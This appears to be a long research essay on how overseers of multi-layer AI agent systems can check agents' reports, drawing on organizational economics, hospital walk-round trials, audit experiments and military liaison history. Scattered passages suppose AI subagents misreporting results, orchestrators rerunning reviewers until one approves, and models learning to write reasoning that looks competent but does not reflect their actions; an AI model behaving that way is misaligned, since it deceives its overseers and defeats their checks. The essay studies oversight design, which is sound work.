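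The overseer can test whether telling a model that someone will read its trace changes how often it misreports. Randomly chosen runs would include this notice. Readers would check all the runs equally closely, without knowing which had the notice, and the overseer would then compare the rates of misreporting in the two groups. Audit experiments on people use a similar comparison. A notice that changes nothing today could still affect a later model, particularly if its developers penalize false reports in training.

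### Arguments for leaving the layer alone

An overseer may sometimes do better not to read the underlying record, even when reading it takes no effort. According to Prat (2005), in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, the economist Bengt Holmström proved in 1979 that more information about an employee never hurts the employer in the usual models where the employer can't fully observe the employee's effort. But the proof assumes that contracts can take account of whatever the employer observes. Later economists dropped that assumption and found cases in which more information does hurt the employer.

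*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) argues that close supervision can reduce initiative. In its model, a manager searches for a project to propose, and the owner may investigate the options too. If the owner learns enough, they choose the project that suits them best. Otherwise, they accept the manager's proposal. The more often the owner investigates, the more often the manager's search is wasted, so the manager searches less.

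Suppose the owner's favorite project is worth $100 to the owner, the manager's favorite is worth $80, and a manager who is left alone finds one 90% of the time. An owner who never investigates gets $72 on average. Now suppose the owner's own investigations succeed 30% of the time:

- If the manager works as hard as before, the owner gets 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 0.9 × 80 = $80.
- If the manager's success rate falls by 30%, to 63%, the owner gets 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 0.63 × 80 = $65.

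Aghion and Tirole conclude that a firm does best to overload its bosses with subordinates, because a boss with too much to do can credibly promise not to interfere. They note that a promise to spend the time on leisure instead would not be credible.

The harm in this example comes entirely from the manager's discouragement. An orchestrator's effort depends on its model, instructions and token budget, and reading the trace after the run can't change work it has already done. So the $80 figure applies, and the overseer gains by looking. Looking during a run can do harm in other ways, such as by filling the orchestrator's context with status messages.

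Aghion and Tirole also limit their argument to projects whose merits nobody knows at the start. When both sides know what counts as wrongdoing, as with tax evasion, they accept that more checking improves behavior. Searching a trace for false claims is more like a tax audit than choosing a project. Their argument could apply to AI through training, though. If developers penalized a model whenever an overseer overruled it, later versions might learn to make only safe proposals. The developers could prevent this by changing how they used the overrulings, without asking overseers to stop reading traces.

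Crémer (1995) argues in *Arm's Length Relationships* that easier access to information about performance can weaken incentives by making threats less credible. Suppose an employer threatens to dismiss anyone who misses a target. An employer who can't find out why a worker missed it may well carry out the threat, but one who can easily learn that the worker is capable and was just unlucky will want to keep them. Workers who expect this have less reason to work hard, so the employer might have been better off without the information.

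Crémer's argument about threats of dismissal doesn't apply directly to an orchestrator, which has no job to lose. A closer parallel to such a threat is a rule for accepting work. An overseer might decide to reject any report that doesn't link to the test output, then read the trace, find a good excuse for the missing link and accept the report anyway. But software can enforce the rule whatever the overseer has read. The argument is probably more relevant to companies that sell AI agents, because a vendor that can always explain a failure to a well-informed and sympathetic customer has less reason to prevent the next one.

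Prat models an expert who wants to seem able, and an employer who can observe either the result of the expert's decision alone or both the decision and its result. If the employer can see the decision, the expert may do what an able expert would be expected to do, and ignore private evidence that points the other way. In Prat's example, the expert is right five times in eight when the employer sees only the result, but half the time when the employer also sees the decision.

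An orchestrator isn't building a reputation during a run, but training could have a similar effect. If graders reward reasoning that looks competent, a model may learn to write such reasoning even when it doesn't reflect what determines the model's actions. Developers therefore have a reason to be careful about grading written reasoning, but this doesn't justify an overseer ignoring a trace that already exists.

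Friebel and Raith (2004) make the most direct argument against skip-level contact in *Abuse of Authority and Hierarchical Communication*. Managers often recruit their own subordinates, and a good subordinate may be able to convince top management to give them the manager's job. A weak manager may therefore deliberately hire weak people. If the firm makes subordinates communicate only through their manager, a good recruit is less of a threat, and the manager has more reason to hire one.

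The manager also needs good results. Suppose a weak manager's unit succeeds 60% of the time with a good subordinate and 40% of the time with a poor one, and the manager loses the job if it fails. Without skip-level contact, the manager is more likely to keep the job by hiring a good subordinate. But if skip-level contact gives a good subordinate a 50% chance of replacing the manager, hiring one lowers the manager's chance of keeping the job to 30%, so a poor subordinate is the safer choice.

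Even for human managers, this argument doesn't always support a ban. In the working paper version, Friebel and Raith (2001) show that fully open communication can be best if top management has some control over hiring, if future output is especially valuable, or if openness has other benefits. Firms can also protect managers in other ways, such as offering severance pay or promoting good subordinates into different units.

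An orchestrator has a similar power, because it often chooses its subagents and writes their instructions, but it lacks the motive. In Friebel and Raith's equations, the effect of openness on hiring is proportional to the gap between the manager's wage and what they would earn after losing the job. If that gap is zero, openness doesn't affect hiring, and only its benefits remain. An orchestrator has no wage, and a subagent can't take the orchestrator's job by exposing it.

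A model could still behave like a self-protective manager, either because it imitates the people in its training data or because training penalized it when someone exposed its mistakes. Researchers would have to look for this in actual models, since Friebel and Raith's theory does not predict it for an agent with nothing at stake. *Transparency in Hierarchies* (Hofmann and Indjejikian, 2024) also models an organization with a principal, a manager and workers, and finds that more precise monitoring of the workers reduces conflicts of interest.

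These arguments matter more when one of the layers is a person. Suppose a team leader sets up the agents and reports on their work to a director. A director who reads the traces is also checking on the team leader, who, unlike the agents, has a career to protect. The team leader might then take less initiative, or choose agents and tasks that are unlikely to produce embarrassing traces.

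## Surveys and field experiments on managers who go past their deputies

Tullock and Downs both expected ambitious subordinates to slant what they tell their superiors. In *Upward Communication in Industrial Hierarchies* (1962), William Read looked for this among 52 managers and their immediate superiors at three companies. Each manager rated how much trouble various problems were causing in the job, and the superior rated how much the same problems affected that manager. Read treated agreement between the two sets of ratings as a measure of how accurately the manager communicated upward.

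The more strongly managers wanted promotion, the less their ratings agreed with their superiors', with a correlation of about 0.4. The link was weaker when the manager trusted the superior. The disagreement doesn't prove that anyone hid anything, since ambitious managers may have taken on work that their superiors understood less well.

Later research supported Read's finding about trust more consistently than the one about ambition, the motive that Tullock emphasized. According to *Upward communication filtering in the project management environment*, O'Reilly and Roberts (1974) and Burchette and colleagues (1977) also linked trust in a superior to more open and accurate communication. O'Reilly (1978) found only weak statistical support for a link between ambition and deliberate distortion and concluded that ambition mattered little. Burchette and colleagues had reached the same conclusion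 after studying four organizations.

In 1986, Fulk and Mani surveyed more than 300 employees of a public utility about how they altered messages to their supervisors. The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect* lists the four methods the survey covered: passing on only some of the messages received, withholding useful information, changing the content, and summarizing in a way that stressed some parts over others. Employees who trusted their supervisors reported less distortion, and those who were unsure of their role reported more. The answers were anonymous self-reports, so they leave out any distortion the employees didn't notice.

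Superiors may not notice that the feedback they receive from staff is distorted. Tourish's *Critical upward feedback in organisations* describes a survey of 146 staff at a health care organization, with interviews and focus groups. Informal feedback to senior managers was rare and too positive. The managers overestimated how much of it they received and were unwilling to consider that it might be distorted.

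Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser (1970) showed that people hold back bad news even when they have no career at stake. Their 36 participants thought they were comparing deodorants. Each one learned that another participant, Glenn Lester, should call home for some very good or very bad news. An actor playing Lester then walked in. *Media Selection for the Delivery of Good and Bad News* (Head, Griffin and Bateman, 1984) reports that 35 of the 36 told Lester about the message. When the news was good, 82% also told him it was good, but when it was bad, only 26% told him it was bad, even after he asked whether they knew anything else.

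Lester was a stranger and a peer, so these percentages don't measure what employees tell a boss. Tesser, Rosen and Conlee (1972) varied who heard the news. When the person it concerned came back into the room, all participants passed on good news but only half passed on bad news. When an uninvolved bystander came back instead, 85% said whether the news was good or bad. Someone with no stake in a project may therefore hear more about its problems than the person in charge, which is one reason to send an observer, as military commanders have done.

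A duty to report may also help. Head and colleagues had 35 students play middle managers who had to relay budget decisions to supervisors below them. The students most often delivered refusals in person. Head and colleagues suggest their results differed from the earlier ones partly because they told the students to pass on the news, whereas Rosen and Tesser let participants choose. The experiment can't show how much the instruction mattered, because every student received it.

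Psychologists disagree about why people hold back bad news. Dibble (2017), in *It's More Than Self-Presentation*, asked students to imagine glimpsing a friend's exam score. Among the 309 students in the analysis, reluctance to share the score averaged 5.4 on a seven-point scale if the friend had failed and 2.3 if the friend had passed. Fear of upsetting the friend predicted reluctance much better than fear of blame did. The Decision Lab describes an earlier experiment by Bond and Anderson in which people hesitated to deliver bad test results only if they believed the test-taker could watch them do it, which suggests they were concerned about appearances. Dibble's students described what they would feel, while Bond and Anderson timed what people did, so both motives may be real.

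### Whether employees speak up to leaders several levels above them

A senior manager who suspects that deputies are softening the news can talk to the deputies' subordinates. Detert and Treviño (2010), in *Speaking Up to Higher-Ups*, studied how such managers affect what employees are willing to say. They conducted 89 interviews in two manufacturing units and two research units at a high-tech multinational. They chose units whose answers to the company's survey questions about speaking up differed widely.

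Psych Safety's *Speaking Up to Higher-Ups* summarizes a study of why speaking up seemed risky or pointless to employees. They mentioned leaders two to five levels above them nearly as often as their immediate bosses, but for different reasons. With immediate bosses, employees mentioned futility about 1.8 times as often as fear, usually because they thought the boss couldn't fix the problem. With higher-level leaders, fear was more common, and employees who expected nothing to happen thought the leader wouldn't care. Much of the fear was a habit of deferring to rank and had little to do with anything the leader had done.

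Formal channels for speaking up, such as hotlines and scripted skip-level meetings, may even increase employees' fear of doing so, because having such channels implies that speaking up is dangerous. One employee asked who paid the ombudsman's salary, apparently doubting the ombudsman's independence.

Detert and Treviño recorded beliefs at one company. They didn't measure who spoke up or whether what they said was accurate, and they offered their explanations as propositions for others to test. Even so, their interviews suggest a problem with the bypasses that Downs recommended. A manager who talks to someone three levels down gets another report, and that person may be more guarded than the deputy would have been. Watching the work depends less on what people are willing to say.

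### A randomized trial of management by walking around

In management by walking around, which originated at Hewlett-Packard, senior managers regularly visit the people who do the work, observe them and ask what could be better. Many hospitals adopted the practice to improve safety after one health care system reported good results.

The early evidence came from hospitals that had chosen to try such visits. AHRQ PSNet, a US government website on patient safety, describes a study in which seven hospitals attempted them. Only two carried them through, and staff attitudes to safety improved in both. The results are therefore weak evidence of what happens in a typical hospital.

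Tucker and Singer (2013) ran a randomized experiment, reported in *The Effectiveness of Management-By-Walking-Around*. They recruited 92 randomly selected American hospitals for a safety survey, randomly assigned 24 of them to an 18-month program, and used the other 68 as controls. The program began in January 2005 and covered operating and recovery rooms, intensive care units, emergency departments, and medical or surgical wards.

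Each cycle focused on one work area and lasted about three months:

1. Four senior managers, such as the chief executive and the chief nursing officer, each spent between 30 minutes and two hours in the area, watching different people or processes.
2. Senior managers held a meeting with a larger group of the area's staff to discuss safety.
3. Managers and selected staff listed the problems, decided what to do and assigned people to do it.
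4. The hospital made the changes, and managers were supposed to tell the staff about them.

The managers then moved to another area. Hospitals completed an average of one cycle in each of four areas, so most nurses saw about three months of the 18-month program.

The published accounts disagree about the number of hospitals. Of the 24 selected, 20 completed the program. Of the other four, one went out of business, one was bought by another company, and two had heavy turnover among senior managers. The 20 hospitals supplied data on 58 work areas, but the main analysis covered only 56 because two lacked the financial stress score it required.

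Tucker and Singer's abstract and the working paper, *A Randomized Field Study of a Leadership WalkRoundsTM-Based Intervention* (2012), both refer to 19 hospitals. The press release, Harvard School of Public Health's *‘Management by Walking Around’ programs in hospitals may do more harm* (2014), refers to 56 areas in 20 hospitals. Nobody explains the difference, but the two missing areas probably belonged to the same hospital, because the financial-stress score applies to a whole hospital and each of the 20 had at least two areas in the program. If so, 20 hospitals completed the program and the main comparison includes 19 of them.

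Tucker and Singer measured the effect by asking nurses how much they agreed, on a five-point scale, with four statements that quality and safety were improving. The average fell from 3.78 to 3.69 in the program's areas and stayed at 3.8 in 138 similar areas of 48 control hospitals. The program lowered the rating by 0.17 points, or about 4.5%, after adjustment for hospital size, a low starting score and other differences.

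That estimate is barely statistically significant. Its standard error is 0.08, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to a third of a point. The estimate also depends on the adjustments, since the unadjusted gap was only about 0.09. Twenty control hospitals didn't complete the second survey, and the response rate fell from 52% to 39%, so the nurses who answered may differ from those who didn't.

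The ratings also don't show whether patients became less safe. Hospitals refused to share their incident records, and clinical figures made public later showed no significant effect. The visits may have made nurses notice existing problems. A safety officer at one hospital told the researchers that the program heightened people's awareness and became "a bone of contention" if they saw no solutions. So Tucker and Singer have some evidence that the program disappointed nurses, but very little that it harmed care.

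### What separated better results from worse ones

The change in ratings varied widely around the average, from a rise of 1.33 points in one area to a fall of 2.25 in another. Tucker and Singer tested whether the way each area dealt with its problems could explain this variation.

Staff in 24 areas at eight hospitals scored each problem for severity, likelihood and how easy it would be to solve. Staff on one ward were keeping protective equipment on patients' overbed tables, which they rated as an easy problem to fix. The first storage cart arrived six days after a manager's visit. The ward gave a much higher priority score to the trouble newly diagnosed diabetics had getting blood sugar meters, which took a vendor's help to solve.

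Ratings improved more in areas where easy problems made up a larger share of those solved. The regression coefficient was 1.00, which Tucker and Singer interpret as a one-point gain for every extra 27 percentage points of easy problems. This appears to be a mistake, because an effect that large is hard to reconcile with the standard deviation of rating changes across these areas, which was only 0.53 points. The coefficient is more likely the difference in gains between an area where none of the solved problems were easy and one where all of them were. An extra 27 percentage points would then correspond to a gain of about 0.27 points.

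Solving the most serious problems had no detectable benefit, but the test was weak because staff in 88% of the areas had dealt with their top-ranked problem, leaving only about three areas for comparison.

Across all 58 areas, Tucker and Singer found that ratings also improved more where a larger share of the problems had a senior manager responsible for getting them solved. They report a gain of 0.79 for an extra 23 percentage points in that share, but 0.18 is more likely, for the same reason as before.

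They conclude that visits helped only when they led to action. The two patterns fit this conclusion, as do some of their cases. In one of the most improved wards, the medication room was too small for two nurses to work in at once. The chief operating officer had considered this "a little thing" until watching nurses prepare medicines there. The hospital then moved them to a larger room. In an emergency department whose rating fell from 4.4 to 3.0, staff had complained of long waits for lab results. The manager spent their whole 30-minute meeting assigning priority scores, and the department listed no solutions to its problems.

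However, a more direct measure of action doesn't support the conclusion. The average area took action on 11 of the 19 problems it identified, and areas that solved a larger share of their problems didn't improve noticeably more. The estimate is too imprecise to rule out a benefit, but it isn't evidence of one. Tucker and Singer also didn't randomly assign areas to solve easy problems or to put senior managers in charge, so areas with energetic managers may have done both and improved for other reasons.

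The largest falls deserve particular caution because only about five nurses per work area answered the second survey. A few unhappy people could therefore lower an area's score a lot. One of the five areas with the largest falls had also started at 5.0, the highest possible rating, so its score could not have risen.

### Nurses who met an executive and nurses who didn't

In *The effect of executive walk rounds on nurse safety climate attitudes*, Thomas, Sexton and colleagues (2005) tested walk rounds at a 711-bed teaching hospital in Houston. They randomly assigned 11 of its 23 units to receive walk rounds and used the other 12 as controls. A vice president or assistant vice president visited each chosen unit three times, about four weeks apart, and talked with staff for 30 to 60 minutes. The executives asked, for example, whether any recent near misses could have harmed a patient. They promised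 confidentiality and asked each participant to tell two colleagues about the session.

Staff completed a survey about their unit's attitude to safety before and after the visits, and Thomas and colleagues converted the answers to a 100-point scale. The table shows the nurses' average scores. The researchers found no effect on other staff.

| Comparison | With walk rounds | Without walk rounds |
|---|---|---|
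| All nurses in the assigned units, before | 76.78 | 78.97 |
| All nurses in the assigned units, after | 78.33 | 77.93 |
| 85 nurses who took part, against 198 control nurses who didn't, after | 81.01 | 74.88 |

Assigning a unit to walk rounds made no detectable difference to its nurses' scores. The six-point gap in the last row is statistically significant, and Thomas and colleagues conclude from it that walk rounds improve the attitudes of nurses who take part. But they randomly assigned units, not which nurses attended. Executives came only during the day, so night-shift nurses couldn't take part, and some day-shift nurses were too busy or chose not to. Nurses on a calmer shift, or with a better opinion of management, may have been more likely to attend and would have given higher scores anyway.

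The table gives another reason for doubt. Control nurses averaged 77.93 overall, but those who said they hadn't taken part averaged 74.88. If these averages can be combined by simple arithmetic, the remaining control nurses must have averaged about 82, slightly more than the participants in the units with walk rounds. Some of these remaining nurses had attended a session while working in another unit, and others weren't sure whether they had. So people who remember meeting an executive, or think they might have, may simply be more positive about safety.

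The trial was small, and three visits may be too few to change a whole unit. By the second survey, the hospital had also dealt with only eight of the 12 themes that staff raised. Together with Tucker and Singer's experiment, the trial gives little support to the idea that executive visits improve staff attitudes across a unit.

Neither experiment tested whether executives learned more from visiting than they would have from their deputies' reports. Tucker and Singer's program collected 1,245 problems, but nobody recorded how many of them department managers had already reported upward. The medication room story suggests that seeing a problem can change an executive's judgment of it, but it is one anecdote. Researchers in Indonesia and India came closer to such a test by comparing official reports with physical measurements.

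### Checking reports against roads and smokestacks

In *Monitoring Corruption* (2007), Benjamin Olken studied more than 600 Indonesian villages about to build roads with money from a national program. Village officials reported what they spent. Olken's engineers estimated what each finished road had cost by digging into it to measure the materials and asking suppliers about prices and villagers about wages. Olken treated the gap between the two figures as missing money.

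Villages normally faced about a 4% chance of an audit by the central government. Before construction began, randomly selected villages learned that they would certainly be audited. Missing spending fell by about 8 percentage points, from roughly 28% to 19%, so even a certain audit eliminated only about 30% of it. The auditors found fault in most villages, but many findings concerned paperwork, which seldom leads to punishment. Officials in audited villages also gave more of the project's jobs to their relatives, so some of the corruption may have shifted to forms that auditors were less likely to object to.

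Olken also tested whether villagers could do the monitoring. Some villages received hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials accounted for the money, and some also received anonymous comment forms. Attendance rose, but total missing spending hardly changed. The invitations did reduce missing wages. Villagers know when they haven't been paid, but may not be able to tell whether a road contains the right amount of gravel. Going past the officials to the villagers worked only where villagers could see the problem and had a reason to complain.

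In Gujarat, India, the auditors themselves were unreliable. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with 473 industrial plants. The state required the plants to hire outside auditors to measure their pollution, and each plant chose and paid its own. Under this system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit.

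For about half of the plants, the researchers changed the system in four ways:

- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
- They sent independent staff to repeat a random sample of the measurements, a procedure known as back-checking.
- In the second year, they paid auditors more for accurate readings.

Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report a plant as compliant when it wasn't. The plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the plants with the worst readings, which were the ones the regulator was most likely to punish. These effects are large for a change in how auditors work, but they come from the whole package, so the experiment can't show what back-checks would have achieved if the plants had still chosen and paid the auditors.

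### What applies to AI agents

The evidence on independent measurement transfers most easily to AI systems, because measurement works regardless of why a report is wrong. Olken's engineers would have found the missing gravel whether officials had stolen it or miscounted it. An engineer who reruns the refund tests can likewise catch a wrong report without knowing why it is wrong.

Back-checks are useful when the overseer relies on another model to review the agents' reports. Suppose the reviewing model approves 1,000 claims, and a person compares 100 of them, chosen at random, with the traces. If eight are unsupported, the model has probably approved about 80 unsupported claims in total. Without this comparison, the overseer knows only how many problems the model has flagged, and a low number could mean that the reports are accurate or that the model misses most errors.

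The overseer should also choose the reviewer, or have software choose it. In Gujarat, the people under inspection picked the inspectors and had an obvious motive to pick lenient ones. An orchestrator without such a motive will still end up with a lenient review if it keeps starting new reviewers until one approves the work, even if each reviewer is honest.

The reductions in missing money and pollution transfer less easily to AI agents, because they came from people who expected consequences. If agents don't respond to checks, someone has to act on the results, for instance by stopping a release or rewriting the instructions. If an engineer finds the one-yen discrepancy in the trace but has no authority to delay the payments service, reading the trace won't protect customers. This is a stronger reason to give someone that authority than Tucker and Singer's result, which concerned nurses'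 opinions and wasn't randomized.

If the same instructions govern hundreds of runs, requiring the output of every failed test is an attractive fix because the requirement takes a minute to write and applies to every run. But the overseer should check whether it works, since Stojanovska and colleagues found that telling subagents to report their failures helped only a little.

Fear, trust and career worries probably don't carry over to AI subagents in the same form. An overseer can read a subagent's trace without having to persuade the subagent to speak up, and no manager in between can punish the subagent for what the trace contains. A subagent also has no morale to lose if the overseer reads its output and does nothing. But a model could have learned from human writing to soften bad news. Researchers could test this by repeating the 1972 experiment with agents, telling some that their report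 will go to the person whose project has failed and others that it will go to an uninvolved reader, and comparing how often each group mentions the failure.

The results on morale still apply to the people who work with the agents. Engineers who read traces and flag problems are in much the same position as the nurses. If they flag the same rounding error three times and the company releases the service anyway, they will probably read later traces less carefully.

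## Military history and doctrine on commanders' own observers

Military commanders have much the same problem as the overseer of a layered AI system. They answer for thousands of people they can't see, and most of what they know comes from reports that subordinates write and other headquarters condense. Many commanders have therefore sent a trusted officer to observe directly. Van Creveld, in *Command in War* (1985), called such an officer a directed telescope, because the commander can point one at the enemy, the terrain or any part of his own army.

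*The Role of Battle Captains in Brigade and Battalion Tactical Operations Centers* (Engel, 1999) quotes van Creveld on why routine reports aren't enough. Like Tullock, van Creveld expected reports to lose meaning at each level, and he thought standard forms made this worse. The commander's own observers, whom van Creveld called a "directed telescope", bring back less structured information about whatever the commander needs to know at that moment.

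Van Creveld expected telescopes to supplement reports. Ideally, the commander uses the reports to decide which questions to ask and the telescope to answer them. Engel, a US Army major, gives the example of a battalion status board showing that only 50% of B Company's tanks are fully working, compared with 85% in the other companies. The board doesn't show why, so the commander sends someone to find out. The commander knows to check B Company only because the board has a figure for each company. If the battalion had four equal companies and the board showed only the average, the commander would see 76% and wouldn't know where to send anyone.

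Routine reports can also arrive too late. Griffin (1985), in *The Directed Telescope*, a historical study for the US Army, describes the Battle of the Somme in 1916. The British commander, Douglas Haig, depended on telephone and telegraph messages from division headquarters, whose staff were too far back to know what the fighting was like. Almost 60,000 British soldiers were killed, wounded or missing after one day, and the scale of the defeat took several more days to become clear. Griffin blames the lack of a directed telescope. An observer might well have brought the news sooner, but Haig would not necessarily have changed the plan.

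### Napoleon's aides and Montgomery's liaison officers

Napoleon found that his commanders' written reports lacked detail, were often biased, and contained almost nothing about morale and leadership. He used two groups of officers to check and supplement them. Engel counts eight to twelve senior aides, who went on long missions with little guidance, and about a dozen junior officers, who carried messages or looked into one local matter. According to Griffin, the junior officers needed two years' service with troops, and Napoleon picked them personally.

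Napoleon's orders to these aides combined precise questions with open ones. He told General Bertrand to leave for Worms at dawn and make sure the guard could cross the river there. Bertrand was then to inspect the defenses and supplies at Kassel and find out whether a surprise attack could take the fortress at Hanau. Another aide, Lebrun, had to describe the state of an entire corps, including its infantry, artillery, stores and hospitals. He was also to report rumors, which no standard form would have covered, and anything else that might interest the emperor.

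The aides often spoke in Napoleon's name, so they could answer a commander's questions about what Napoleon wanted. Griffin quotes the orders to Bertrand and Lebrun but not what the two aides reported back or what Napoleon did in response. The orders are good evidence of how the system worked, but not of how much it helped.

Field Marshal Bernard Montgomery, who led the 21st Army Group in northwestern Europe in 1944 and 1945, had six to eight liaison officers, mostly majors, who lived at his forward headquarters and reported directly to him. They were combat veterans, and many had been wounded. Most did not want a military career, so they had less of the motive that Tullock blamed for slanted reports.

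Their day went roughly as follows:

1. After the morning briefing, they traveled to different parts of the front. They could go anywhere in the army group's area and question any commander.
2. Each collected specific facts. Montgomery told one of them, the Canadian major Dick Malone, to bring "no highlights, exact details". Malone had to find the real front line, the ammunition supply, the number of casualties and the state of morale. He also had to see the local commander in person and ask about the next day's plan.
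3. They returned to headquarters and reported to Montgomery, who questioned them closely. Winston Churchill watched one of these sessions, which lasted nearly two hours. With eight officers, that would be about 15 minutes each.

Churchill valued the sessions as a cross-check on reports from the various headquarters. Montgomery still received those reports, so he could compare two accounts of the same day. He also challenged the liaison officers' accounts before accepting them. Griffin considers taking an observer's word at face value one of the worst misuses of the system, because it has led to decisions that lost battles.

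The officers had no formal command over the units they visited, but Montgomery sometimes had them ask a division's commander why progress was so slow. The commander would probably have taken this as a rebuke, even when a major asked politely. Griffin reports that many units resented the visitors at first but that most came to accept them, partly because the officers were modest and didn't gossip.

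### Phantom's patrols and radio interception

The GHQ Liaison Regiment, known as Phantom, did similar work on a larger scale. The British Army formed it in 1939 to get news from the front to senior headquarters faster than normal channels could. A patrol with a long-range radio worked at a division's headquarters or with one of its forward units. It sent coded messages directly to a Phantom squadron, usually next to the field army's headquarters, and the squadron passed them to the operations staff. An American report on the Normandy campaign found that information usually got through within half an hour of the event.

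Headquarters that were bypassed still got the information. Phantom detachments at the corps in between and at its other divisions listened to the same transmission, decoded it and gave it to their own commanders. When Allied forces encircled the German troops in the Falaise pocket in August 1944, two corps commanders knew before the commanders of their leading divisions did.

Phantom also had a source that didn't depend on anyone reporting upward. A separate intercept service, which merged with Phantom's patrols in 1944, listened to friendly units' radio traffic. The officers were talking to each other to fight the battle, so they had less reason to shape their words for army headquarters. The closest equivalent in an AI system is reading the messages agents exchange while they work. Such messages can still be wrong, and interception misses whatever people don't say over the radio.

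Commanders often thought Phantom's officers were spies. One senior American in Normandy greeted his Phantom officer with "What the hell are you doing here?" According to Griffin, the regiment responded by adopting strict rules. Officers could send facts but not their own conclusions, and every message had to name its source, usually the host unit's commander or a staff officer. One message from August 13, 1944, names a major in an armored division's operations section as the source for "no change" in the forward positions up to 6:30 a.m.

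These rules made messages easier to check and less threatening to the host, but they had a drawback. A patrol that passes on only what the division's staff tells it is just sending the division's report faster. It adds independent evidence only if it sees something itself or hears it on the radio.

General George Patton built a similar service for the US Third Army out of a cavalry group. Its patrols reported directly to army headquarters, which often knew more than the corps between it and the front. To calm suspicion, patrol officers had standing orders to get each message approved by the division's operations officer or another responsible staff member. This approval protects against mistakes, but it also means the division's staff can block bad news. Patton also got information from his own staff, whom he sent to frontline units every day.

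### Hentsch at the Marne

In September 1914, a German staff officer went to find out what was happening at the Battle of the Marne and ordered an army to retreat. By the morning of September 8, Helmuth von Moltke, who directed the German armies as chief of the General Staff, had heard nothing from the First or Second Army for two days. Edmonds (1922) writes in *The Hentsch Inquiry* that Moltke's headquarters in Luxembourg was more than 150 miles from the First Army and that radio messages took eight to twelve hours. A gap of about 50 kilometers had opened between the two armies, and British troops were marching into it.

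Moltke sent Lieutenant Colonel Richard Hentsch, an intelligence chief who had visited both armies three days earlier. He gave Hentsch his instructions orally, and neither man made notes of their final conversation. According to Herwig's *The Marne, 1914* (2009), Hentsch told a companion on the journey that he regretted not having written orders and feared becoming the scapegoat.

There are two main versions of what Moltke authorized. According to the findings of a 1917 German army inquiry, signed by General Erich Ludendorff, Hentsch was to bring back a clear picture of the situation. He could give binding orders only if the armies on the right wing had already begun to withdraw, in which case he was to direct their movements to close the gap. Hentsch claimed broader authority, writing that he had full powers to issue orders in the Supreme Command's name and could order the whole army to retreat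 "in case of necessity".

Hentsch left Luxembourg at 10 a.m. and visited the Fifth, Fourth and Third Armies first. They seemed to be doing well, and he told Moltke so. He reached the Second Army at 6:45 p.m. Its staff wagons were already pointing north, which suggested it was preparing to withdraw. The army's commander, Karl von Bülow, described its situation as extremely serious, and either Bülow or a staff officer called the army "cinders". Hentsch told Bülow that the First Army couldn't hold out and would have to pull back, and that he had full authority to order this. He hadn't yet visited the First Army on this trip, and Bülow had no reports from it.

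At 9:02 the next morning, after Hentsch had left, Bülow announced that the Second Army was retreating. Hentsch reached the First Army's headquarters and, that afternoon, ordered that army to retreat too. Its chief of staff, Hermann von Kuhl, argued vigorously against the order.

The 1917 inquiry cleared Hentsch. It found that Bülow had decided independently to withdraw, so a withdrawal had already begun and Hentsch was entitled to give orders. But in Herwig's account, Hentsch had influenced that decision by telling Bülow the evening before that the neighboring army was in danger and would have to pull back. An observer whose authority depends on an event shouldn't be in a position to help cause it.

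Historians still disagree about the mission:

- **Hentsch's authority.** Herwig thinks that Moltke most likely did allow him to start a general withdrawal if the First Army's situation made it necessary. *The Reverse Side of Auftragstaktik part 4* calls Moltke's directive ambiguous and considers the question unsettled. The only document from the time is Hentsch's own report, written a week later.
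- **Responsibility for the retreat.** Germany's official history puts much of the blame on Hentsch. Herwig blames Bülow, who made no attempt to contact Moltke or the First Army, even though a telephone unit with the equipment to lay a line was sitting idle.
- **Whether the retreat was necessary.** The inquiry left this to later historians. Some scholars consider Bülow's decision sound, but Herwig argues that the Allies hadn't made a major breakthrough and that the Second Army could have held its ground.

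After the war, Peyton March, the US Army's chief of staff, was amazed that senior generals had obeyed Hentsch, an unknown lieutenant colonel who was exceeding his authority. Edmonds, a British general, found it much less strange. The German army had long expected liaison officers from supreme headquarters to explain orders and, if necessary, to give them. Three days before the mission, Hentsch had brought the First Army an order to turn toward Paris, then told its staff that there was no hurry.

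Even emissaries without authority to give orders could have a similar effect. Herwig describes four whom Moltke's headquarters sent to the Sixth Army with general talking points. The Kaiser had warned one of them not to let suggestions sound like orders, but the Sixth Army's commander still took what they said as the supreme command's thinking.

### Joffre's inspectors and the helicopters over Vietnam

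On the French side, Joseph Joffre had clearer control of his observers but gave some of them too much power. He attached captains and majors to subordinate headquarters to inspect units, deliver instructions and check that commanders had followed his orders. They reported to him in person when they returned. Griffin thinks the arrangement helped people at different levels understand orders, but many commanders lost their posts after adverse reports. Commanders who knew this had good reason to show visiting officers whatever would look best.

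The Germans had a gentler system for trench warfare, in which staff officers visited the same section of the front every week with a questionnaire about morale, supplies and fortifications. According to Griffin, unit commanders eventually stopped treating them as outsiders and spoke more candidly. Familiarity could also make an observer reluctant to report bad news, although Griffin doesn't mention that happening.

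Engel, drawing on van Creveld, describes how direct observation by senior American officers became a problem in the Vietnam War. The army's regular reports filled up with body counts, kill ratios and numbers of pacified villages, from which commanders could learn little about the fighting, so they went to watch battles themselves, which helicopters made easy. A large unit seldom had more than one of its smaller units in contact with the enemy at any time, so everyone looked at the same place.

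A company commander on the ground could therefore have the commanders of his battalion, brigade, division and field force above him in helicopters, stacked in order of rank. Van Creveld wrote that such helicopters often "almost paralyzed" the action they had come to monitor. The company commander had to fight a battle while responding to several superiors, each with a good view and the rank to interfere. This could also discourage initiative, as in Aghion and Tirole's model, but an immediate problem was the number of people demanding his attention.

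Hentsch and the senior officers in helicopters over Vietnam both seem to have had enough access. Hentsch could question generals and their staffs, and the officers could see the battlefield. The trouble came from combining observation with command, under unclear authority in Hentsch's case and under too many authorities at once in Vietnam.

### What the liaison manuals require

Armies use the term *liaison officer* for two different jobs. Montgomery sent his liaison officers to observe and check on his subordinates. In modern doctrine, a liaison officer usually represents one command at another's headquarters. The Air Land Sea Application Center's *JTF LNO Integration* (2003), a manual for all four US services at the time, deals mainly with officers whom a subordinate command sends up to a joint headquarters. These officers are supposed to know the unit that sent them well and speak for it.

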